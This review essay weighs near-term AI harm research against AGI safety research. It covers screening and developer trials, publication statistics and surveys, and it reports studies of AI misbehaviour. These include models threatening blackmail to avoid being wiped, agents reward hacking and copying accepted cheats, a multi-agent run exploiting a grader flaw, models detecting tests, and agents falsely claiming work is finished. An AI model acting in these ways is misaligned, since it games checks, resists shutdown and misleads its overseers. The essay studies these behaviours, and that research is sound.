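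The trial mainly tested whether AI would cause radiologists to miss more cancers. A missed cancer usually shows up as an interval cancer, which a doctor diagnoses after a clear screening and before the next one. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to count AI as no worse if the upper end of the confidence interval was below 1.20. It was, but the confidence interval includes 1, so the trial does not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

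Sensitivity, a secondary outcome, is the share of all these cancers that screening catches. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of such studies, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Sensitivity with AI was therefore 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Gommers and colleagues report a sensitivity of 73.8% without AI. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, and AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44.2%.

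AI led to about 1.4 more cancers found per 1,000 women but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may have spared some women harder treatment later, but other women may have been treated for a cancer that would never have troubled them. Two years of follow-up cannot show how many women were in each group.

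Because these cancers are rare, the trial had to be very large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. The difference was not quite statistically significant.

The women joined the trial in 2021 and 2022, but the software had changed by the time the results on interval cancers appeared in January 2026. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares version 1.7, which the trial used, with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. The trial's conclusion probably still holds for the newer version, since two radiologists would look at more of the cancers.

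### Programmers with and without AI

Trials of programmers have gone out of date much faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report a METR trial with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and the Claude models of early 2025. The researchers calculated

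S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The developers defined their tasks before the coin flip, so they could not make AI look productive by writing longer code or splitting up their work, as they might in a study that counts output. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, including the projects' strict standards, and found evidence for five. They warned that the result did not apply to every kind of programming or to future models. METR (2025) later discussed the risk of overgeneralising as a problem in communicating its research.

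Even trials from about the same time can disagree. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues assigned 96 Google engineers a complex task. Those with AI took about 21% less time, though the estimate was imprecise. The researchers doubted that the figure would hold for other tools or later years.

In August 2025 METR began a follow-up using newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the original developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. AI cut the new developers' time by 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026 and that the experiment was no longer a good way to measure the speedup.

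The study was difficult to run because developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long a task had taken.

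Random assignment cannot correct for tasks that are left out of the experiment. Suppose AI cuts the time needed for a third of all tasks by 60%, saves nothing on the rest, and every task takes equally long without it. AI then saves 20% of the total time. But if developers hold back the tasks where AI helps, even a fair experiment on the remaining tasks will show no saving.

Employers can now learn little about current models from the 19% figure, but the finding that people misjudged AI's effect on their own speed may stay relevant longer. That finding is a reason for caution about a later survey in which METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more valuable AI made their work.

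### Training that carries over to new situations

Anthropic tests its models in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI with access to an organisation's email learns that an employee is about to wipe the AI and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent such threats and also improve behaviour in very different situations.

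Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 invented scenarios like those in the tests, using only transcripts in which the AI behaved well. This helped surprisingly little. They then instructed a model to think carefully about ethics and openness while it wrote the transcripts, and removed that instruction before training on them. The new transcripts contained more moral reasoning and worked much better.

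| Training | Tokens (words or parts of words) | Misbehaviour in three fictional dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more moral reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with more moral reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last set, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. This set was the least like the tests but worked as well as one 28 times larger. Claude drafted each answer in it, then rewrote the answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

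Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit for many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the tests did not improve audit results, while the model trained to give advice did best. The same thing had happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the tests. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

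Some researchers suspect that a model whose safety training doesn't cover a situation falls back on what it learned earlier from ordinary text. It may respond to the dilemma as if continuing a science fiction thriller. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents lasted through further training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models could end up with different values after identical alignment training if they had first been trained on documents describing different values.

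These experiments are good evidence about what caused the improvement, because the researchers compared versions of the same model, but weaker evidence about how widely the improvement generalizes. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with Anthropic's smaller models and say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. They also do not claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

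Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of the company's models, was less encouraging seven months later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, in which the most obvious training method generalised badly. Lindsey's team also investigates incidents in which training has failed, so it sees more of the failures. Neither account gives engineers a way to predict which training will generalise, and Kutasov and colleagues say that they do not fully understand why their best methods work.

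### Cheating that spreads among agents

OpenAI's agents exchanged messages when they attacked Hugging Face, but the records aren't enough to tell how much the messages changed the agents' behaviour. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that the agents probably found the message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been easy to persuade.

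Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, avoided this problem by deciding what each agent would see. He ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round, and wrote down his predictions and methods beforehand. Every agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail, such as a test expecting 2 + 2 to equal 5. The instructions forbade code written just to satisfy a test, such as "if the inputs are 2 and 2, return 5". An honest agent could submit code that failed the faulty test or report the test.

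Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, and 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. He traced most of the increase to one sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Cheating rose to 30 of 68 agents working alone when he gave them that sentence, and fell to 4 of 68 agents in teams when he removed it from their instructions.

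Agents cheated 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% of the time after seeing only honest work. Vaid also showed agents the same cheating code with different labels. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the cheating rate from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats copied them, nearly always despite a "rejected" label.

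The labels matter, so agents seem to treat acceptance as permission. But they also copy rejected cheats, perhaps because a cheat shows them how to pass a test that no correct program can pass. Catching a cheat in a team of agents may therefore not be enough if the other agents can still read it. A warning from an honest agent helped much more if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, but 82% did if it was labelled as accepted.

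Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on another problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is weaker than the ones above because Vaid assigned only the planted agent to cheat. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the contagion does not always last.

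About four fifths of the agents, including all those in the first 14 experiments, ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Other OpenAI models behaved similarly but to different degrees. GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time with no accepted cheat in view and 86% with one in view. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the rates were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases with an accepted cheat in view.

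Vaid's experiments show that seeing a cheat can cause an agent to cheat. He planted the first cheat in most of them, but cheating can also spread without a planted cheater. Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind run in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems. They had solved 37 after about an hour, when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. In the next 27 minutes, the trick spread through their shared library, and the group used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

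### Whether safety tests measure safety

All these experiments depend on construct validity, which here means a score for good behaviour has to measure good behaviour. It may not, partly because more capable models do better on almost every test, whatever its purpose. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how many safety tests mostly measure general capability.

They took 26 chat models and 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They rescaled the scores on each test to have the same average and spread, and combined them into one number for each model:

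capability = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's rescaled score on one test. Principal component analysis, a standard method, gives the weights w that make the combined number vary as much as possible between models, with the overall size of the weights fixed. The combined number accounted for about 71% of the variation across the 12 tests.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by score on each safety test, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%. Below, a higher safety score always means better behaviour.

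| Test | Intended to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Reading long texts, in research on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
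| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | −66.8% |

A company could train a larger model, report a better score on one of the first four tests and call it progress in safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They treat correlations below 40% as low, and the main tests of bias fell below that line. This evidence suggests that the progress companies make anyway will not solve the problems near-term researchers study. The negative correlations are more worrying, because the more capable models flattered their users more. Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation does not make a test good.

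A test with a high correlation can still be useful. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, even if it improved only because it knows more. The problem is deciding whose work produced the improvement, and researchers can largely avoid it by comparing versions of one model. Ren and colleagues note that a common measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy can fairly compare methods on a single model, but mostly tracks accuracy when used to compare different models. *Teaching Claude Why* compares versions of the same model.

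Since 2024 researchers have faced a different problem, because models can recognise when they are being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests because it realised they were tests. Comparing versions of one model does not solve this, because training can improve both a model's behaviour and its ability to recognise tests. Tests in artificial settings may also miss ordinary failings. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, stop early while claiming to have finished, and often cheat on very hard tasks.

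Researchers could once check for some of this by reading a model's written reasoning. Lindsey reports that this is becoming less reliable, because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. His team therefore tries to read the model's internal activity directly. Vaid did so on a small scale with an open model, Llama-3.1-8B. He measured activity associated with being told that cheating was allowed, on a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant having explicit permission. The activity measured 0.49 when the model saw an accepted cheat and 0.35 when it saw the same cheat without labels. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this only modestly supports his view that agents take acceptance as permission.

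#### The comparison with ape language

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compare research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe famously signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Her admirers thought she had invented a name for the swan, but she may have been naming the water and the bird separately. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that Nim mostly copied or responded to his teachers.

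Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming research risks repeating the mistakes of the ape researchers, who, in their view, attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. The blackmail test is easy to criticize on these grounds. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told a journalist that its point was "to have something to describe to policymakers", according to a quotation on Simon Willison's blog (2026). A vivid story can alert people to a risk without showing that a model has a lasting wish to survive.

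The two 2026 studies avoid much of this. Kutasov and colleagues tested a less dramatic explanation, that the model was playing a part in a story, by changing the AI's name. Vaid defined cheating by the submitted code, so nobody has to decide what an agent wanted. He also relied more on the experiments with labels than on the agents' written reasons, because these can leave out the real cause.

The comparison with apes has a limit. If an agent breaks into a computer, the owner needs protection even if the agent was only imitating fiction. The reason for the break-in matters more for predicting what the agent will do elsewhere. Training on better stories might fix the behavior of a model that is playing a part, but a model with a hidden goal might only learn to behave well in stories.

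### What must hold for a result to transfer

An experiment on today's model can inform the design of tomorrow's in two ways, and one requires much more than the other. Let R(model, situation, training) be how often a model misbehaves. Suppose an experimenter finds that

R(today's model, tests, A) < R(today's model, tests, B)

An engineer who has to choose between A and B for the next model needs to know whether

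R(tomorrow's model, real use, A) < R(tomorrow's model, real use, B)

The rates can change, as long as A remains better than B. The experiment is a good guide only if the tests rank the two methods in the same order as real use would. The misbehaviour must also have much the same cause in both models, and A must still act on that cause when the engineer applies it to a larger model with different data.

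Showing that tomorrow's model is safe is much harder. The engineer needs R(tomorrow's model, real use, A) itself to be very low, and has to rule out new kinds of misbehaviour that today's model is too weak to show. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026 and judged the present risk low mainly because the models were not capable enough, a reason that will weaken as they improve.

The evidence on ranking is mixed. Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every released model since Claude Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but it also changed other parts of the training. Results can reverse between companies. Claude Opus 5.5 resisted the cheats in Vaid's experiments, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

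Outsiders often cannot check whether a company's result holds elsewhere, because they have neither the model nor the details of its training. Anthropic researchers reported that a model that learned to cheat in training became misaligned in other ways too. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes how an outside group repeated the experiments using open models and tools. The results were inconsistent, which means that the effect depends on conditions that nobody has yet identified.

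Alex Altair defends theory without experiments on the more basic ground that present models do not show the kind of agency he wants to understand. If dangerous behaviour appears only in much stronger systems, its cause may not exist in today's models, in which case no experiment on them can find it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), thinks that most current models are fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

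One reply is that results need not transfer so far in one step. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, also of Anthropic, argues that if people could align a superintelligence, an automated researcher as able as a human could too, so people would need to align only that researcher. Leike thinks such a system is close, since Claude already writes almost all of his team's research code and does much of its auditing. The experimental results would then have to apply only to systems somewhat stronger than today's. But people would still have to judge whether the automated researcher's work was sound, which is also the main difficulty with Vladimir Nesov's plan to let AI finish the theory of agency.

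Experimenters can also repeat their tests on each new model. Suppose a method has an independent 90% chance of still working on each new generation. After five generations, the chance that it has never failed is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If researchers notice and repair half of the failures in time, the chance of having no unrepaired failure rises to 0.95⁵, or 77%. They can repair only the failures they notice, so a model that recognises tests and behaves well during them is especially dangerous.

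If researchers knew what caused a behaviour, they could check whether the same cause was present in a new model. Interpretability research once aimed at something like this, a full account of how neural networks work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Google DeepMind's team spent 2025 moving away from that ambition towards problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey says Anthropic's team has now made a similar change and favours work likely to help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, even this near-term work may have to apply to the systems that AGI theorists worry about.

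## Publication counts and surveys on whether the two compete

The two kinds of research need not compete, since an experiment on a present model can be useful both to people who worry about AI in courts and to people who worry about AGI. Critics of AGI research have nevertheless said for years that it distracts from present harms. A 2023 *Nature* editorial made this charge prominent by objecting to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and responds to it. Lennard (2026) repeated the charge in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, directing it at company executives and naming data centres and AI weapons as the neglected harms.

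### What the claim means

The distraction claim compares the actual world with one that nobody can observe. Let N be the amount of some resource that goes to present harms. AGI research distracts from those harms if

N(with AGI research) < N(without AGI research)

Evidence that AGI research receives a lot of resources, or that present harms receive too few, is not enough to show that the two compete. The claim also changes with the resource they are said to compete for, and each version needs different evidence.

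| Resource | Evidence that would confirm the claim |
|---|---|
| Attention | People who hear about a future catastrophe worry less about present harms, or editors drop stories about present harms to make room |
| Money | Donors or agencies move grants from present harms to AGI research |
| Talent | Researchers leave work on present harms, or newcomers who would have done it choose AGI research |
| Policy | Governments abandon measures against present harms in favour of rules for future systems |

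Krakovna (2018) answered the first three of these separately in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, written for the Future of Life Institute. She conceded most of the point about the media, whose articles on advanced AI had mostly been alarmist, and said she would be "very happy if the media stopped writing about superintelligence altogether". She rejected the point about money because the main donors to research on advanced AI, such as Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk, cared specifically about that problem and would probably not have paid for safety work limited to present systems. She described the funding as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". On talent, she thought the field was too small to have drained other fields and attracted different people, since someone who cares mostly about social justice is more likely to study biased algorithms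 anyway.

This is the right kind of argument because it is about what the donors would otherwise have done. But Krakovna gave no data on that, and the field she called very small in 2018 has since grown a great deal.

### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller looked for a division between AI safety and AI ethics by examining who works with whom. They collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and kept those that contained at least one of 216 keywords, such as "reward hacking" for safety or "algorithmic bias" for ethics. They then used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

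They then drew a network in which each author with at least two of these papers is a point, and a line joins any two authors who have written a paper together. The network's homophily, meaning the share of lines that join two members of the same community, was 83.1%. The paper's separate figures for each community imply that about 47 of every 100 lines join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 join one of each. If the same people had chosen their co-authors without regard to field, only about half of the lines would have joined members of the same community.

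The 83.1% may exaggerate the gap. By the paper's count, 51% of the authors in the network had used keywords from both lists. The published percentages fit together exactly if Roytburg and Miller left these mixed authors out of the calculation or sorted them into one of the two communities. Leaving them out would remove the people most likely to connect the two communities. But a single keyword from the other list is enough to make an author "mixed", so many of them may not work in both fields.

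#### Comparing the network with chance

Any network would show some separation, so Roytburg and Miller compared theirs with two null models, which are randomised versions of the same data. The first kept every line in place and shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors. The second kept each author's label and number of co-authors but redrew the lines at random. After 1,000 runs of each, the real network was more divided than chance could explain.

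The same comparison makes another of their results less striking. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a handful of brokers, because the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two communities. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 52.9%. Well-connected people lie on a large share of the chains between almost any two groups, so the division between safety and ethics accounts for only about five percentage points. The figure fell to 38.3% when they redrew the lines between co-authors at random, which shows that this network relies on hubs more than a random one does, regardless of field.

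Distances within the network are also mixed evidence. Five steps connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of a given ethics researcher. This scatter among ethics researchers has little to do with safety.

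Co-authorship does not measure competition. Historians and chemists seldom write papers together, but that does not mean chemistry takes money from history. Two groups that do write papers together could still be applying for the same grants. Roytburg and Miller call their result a measure of social and institutional separation, and they decline to judge the distraction argument. They suspect that the quarrel helped cause the separation. To reduce it, they propose joint projects, such as a benchmark that requires a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly.

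### How fast each field has grown

Paper counts give more direct evidence on the claim about talent. Silva and Oduro collected 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to classify each paper, from its title and abstract, as AI ethics, AI safety, reliability or general machine learning. A second pass removed papers in which ethics or safety was only a side issue.

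| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| AI safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| AI ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |

The number of safety papers grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580, and safety papers outnumbered ethics papers in 2025. Ethics papers stayed between about 5% and 7% of all papers throughout.

The share of ethics papers rose by 1.4 percentage points while the share of safety papers rose by 5.9, and the combined share of reliability and general machine learning fell by 7.3. If safety had drawn researchers away from ethics on a large scale, the ethics share should have fallen. Ethics papers also didn't move away from the general conferences on machine learning and language processing, where safety researchers publish 97% of their papers. They made up 4.2% of the papers there in 2025, about the same as their six-year average of 4.1%.

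These counts are fairly good evidence against the idea that people simply moved from one field to the other. But ethics might have grown even faster if safety had not become fashionable, and counting published papers does not show how many students would otherwise have chosen ethics.

### What the papers are about

AGI theory and studies of AI's effects on people are both rare at these conferences. Of 2,182 safety papers, 37 were on agent foundations. Between 2020 and 2025, the number of agent foundations papers rose from about six a year to about eight, but their share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the number of other safety papers grew much faster.

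Three subjects account for 72% of the safety papers: interpretability (35%), red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses (19%), and alignment training (18%). Only 28 papers are about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or the control of untrustworthy models, although these are the dangers that safety advocates speak of most in public.

Silva and Oduro also recorded the methods and evidence mentioned in each abstract. A paper can count in several rows.

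| Method or evidence | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 68.5% | 93.8% |
| Model internals | 2.2% | 37.6% |
| Attacks on models | 3.5% | 21.4% |
| Data from participants | 9.8% | 1.1% |
| Systems in use | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| Audits | 4.9% | 0.4% |

Few safety researchers study systems in use, and few ethics researchers at these conferences do. The 4.8% of ethics papers that do amount to about 200 in six years, or 0.3% of the whole collection, while agent foundations papers make up 0.05%. Much of the ethics literature is technical work on privacy and fair allocation, which researchers can test on standard datasets without contact with the people a system affects. Most of what both communities publish is therefore work on models and algorithms, closer in method to the programme of Amodei and colleagues than to MIRI's theorems or ProPublica's investigation. A funder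 who wanted more theory or more audits could support either without cutting the other.

#### Whose harm counts as a catastrophe

Silva and Oduro draw a different conclusion from their figures. They build on the theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as if he were all of humanity. They argue that AI safety inherits this assumption, so that a harm that might reach everyone counts as a catastrophe, while a harm to Black people counts as bias, however severe it is.

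They stated in advance which results would contradict their claim, and they found none. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. About 11% of the safety papers mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Some researchers have found that filters for toxic language, and even alignment training, harm speakers of African American English. These harms are side effects of safety measures, but the researchers described them as ethics problems. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only 3 describe racial harm in the language of safety.

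Silva and Oduro also worry about policy. AI companies publish frameworks that specify which dangerous capabilities would oblige them to act, and most of these frameworks don't mention discrimination. The frameworks influence which tests people build, and the tests influence which research gets funded and published.

The evidence that safety researchers ignore racial harm is strong, but it does not show that safety research reduced the amount of work on racial harm elsewhere. The number of ethics papers that focus on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, and their share of ethics research stayed at 5–7%.

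#### Limits of the count

The result about race partly reflects the definitions, because the model's instructions were to classify most work on social bias in language models as ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this, so they also examined the vocabulary of the abstracts and the conferences where the papers appeared, neither of which depends on how the model classified a paper.

Silva and Oduro deliberately defined safety narrowly, as work on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe in highly capable systems. Their labels mostly agreed with Roytburg and Miller's on ethics. But of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled safety, Silva and Oduro's model labeled only 27% as safety and 63% as reliability or general machine learning. Ethics had nearly twice as many papers as safety over the six years on the narrow definition, but about the same number on the broad one,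 so a claim that one field has overtaken the other means little unless it says which definition it uses.

The labels themselves are imperfect. A second language model agreed with the first 85% of the time about whether safety or ethics was more than a side issue. Since both models kept most papers, they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance they covered:

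κ = (0.85 − 0.72)/(1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.46

That is only moderate agreement. One of the two researchers reviewed 34 of the disputed cases and sided with the first model in 29, but no independent colleague reviewed them for comparison. The labels for race and harm to people were more reliable.

The count's most important limit for this question is that it leaves out workshops, journals, preprints, company reports and forum posts. Much agent foundations work appears as preprints or on forums such as LessWrong, so 37 is far too low a figure for all theoretical work. The count also misses much near-term research. Neither the COMPAS investigation nor the Swedish screening trial appeared at a conference of this kind, and lawyers, economists and doctors mostly publish elsewhere too.

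### Whether fear of catastrophe crowds out other fears

The claim about public attention is the easiest to test by experiment. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

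Participants then rated several possible outcomes on whether AI could cause them, how likely they were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. If the distraction claim were true of the public, people who had read about extinction should have given lower ratings to immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18. The third found an increase of 0.12, which was not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

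In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After correction for multiple tests, the result narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.051). They tested it again with more people in the third experiment and found a difference of 0.11 in the opposite direction, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

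The LessWrong post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* overstates the study by taking it as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the claim concerns years of coverage. They could also rate every harm highly, while an editor has to choose which stories go on the front page. And they were members of the public, while the people who decide on grants and laws are a small and unusual group. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) more accurately treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

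Other surveys also suggest that the public does not see a need to choose between the two. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64% of American adults held that view and only 8% thought development was too slow. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers.

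In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that public concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health than when they talk about extinction. They think warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting political pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and don't see themselves in the story. If the researchers are right, campaigners who worry mainly about AGI would help their own cause by talking about present harms.

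### What researchers worry about

Surveys of AI researchers report different measures of concern about existential risk, so their results can seem to contradict each other. In the survey described in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only about 3% of researchers expressed concern about existential risk, and researchers were far more interested in near- and medium-term effects on society. The same article adds that a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future advanced AI. In an older survey that Hoes and Gilardi mention, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction from human-level AI at 5%.

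These answers are compatible. Someone can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still name misuse or job losses when asked what worries them. A person can also worry about losing control of an AI system without calling it an existential risk. Which camp researchers appear to support can therefore depend on how a question is worded.

The newest survey suggests that concern is now widespread. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This does not show which kind of research they would prioritise. A slowdown would give more time both to theorists working on agency and to regulators dealing with discrimination, so people in either camp could support it.

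*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The five risks they expected to do the most severe harm within five years were dangerous capabilities, competitive pressure between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. This list includes risks that concern each of the two camps, since AI ethics has long worried about concentration of power and false information. The experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

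The worst danger isn't necessarily the best one to research, because it may be one that no researcher knows how to reduce or one that plenty of people already work on. *Expert Survey* comes closer to ranking research, because its 53 experts rated 105 areas of technical research for tractability as well as importance. They favoured early warning and monitoring, tests for specific dangerous capabilities, the study of how abilities emerge as models grow, and better oversight of agents. Researchers can study most of these on existing models, so the experts' preferences resemble what the conferences already publish. However, the list contained only technical research on safety and security, so the experts could not rate studies of courts or hospitals. The ratings also don't measure marginal value, which also depends on how much money and labour an area already has.

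### Money and staff

Spending data would be the most direct test of the distraction claim, but companies do not publish what they spend on safety, and donors define the fields differently. The available figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

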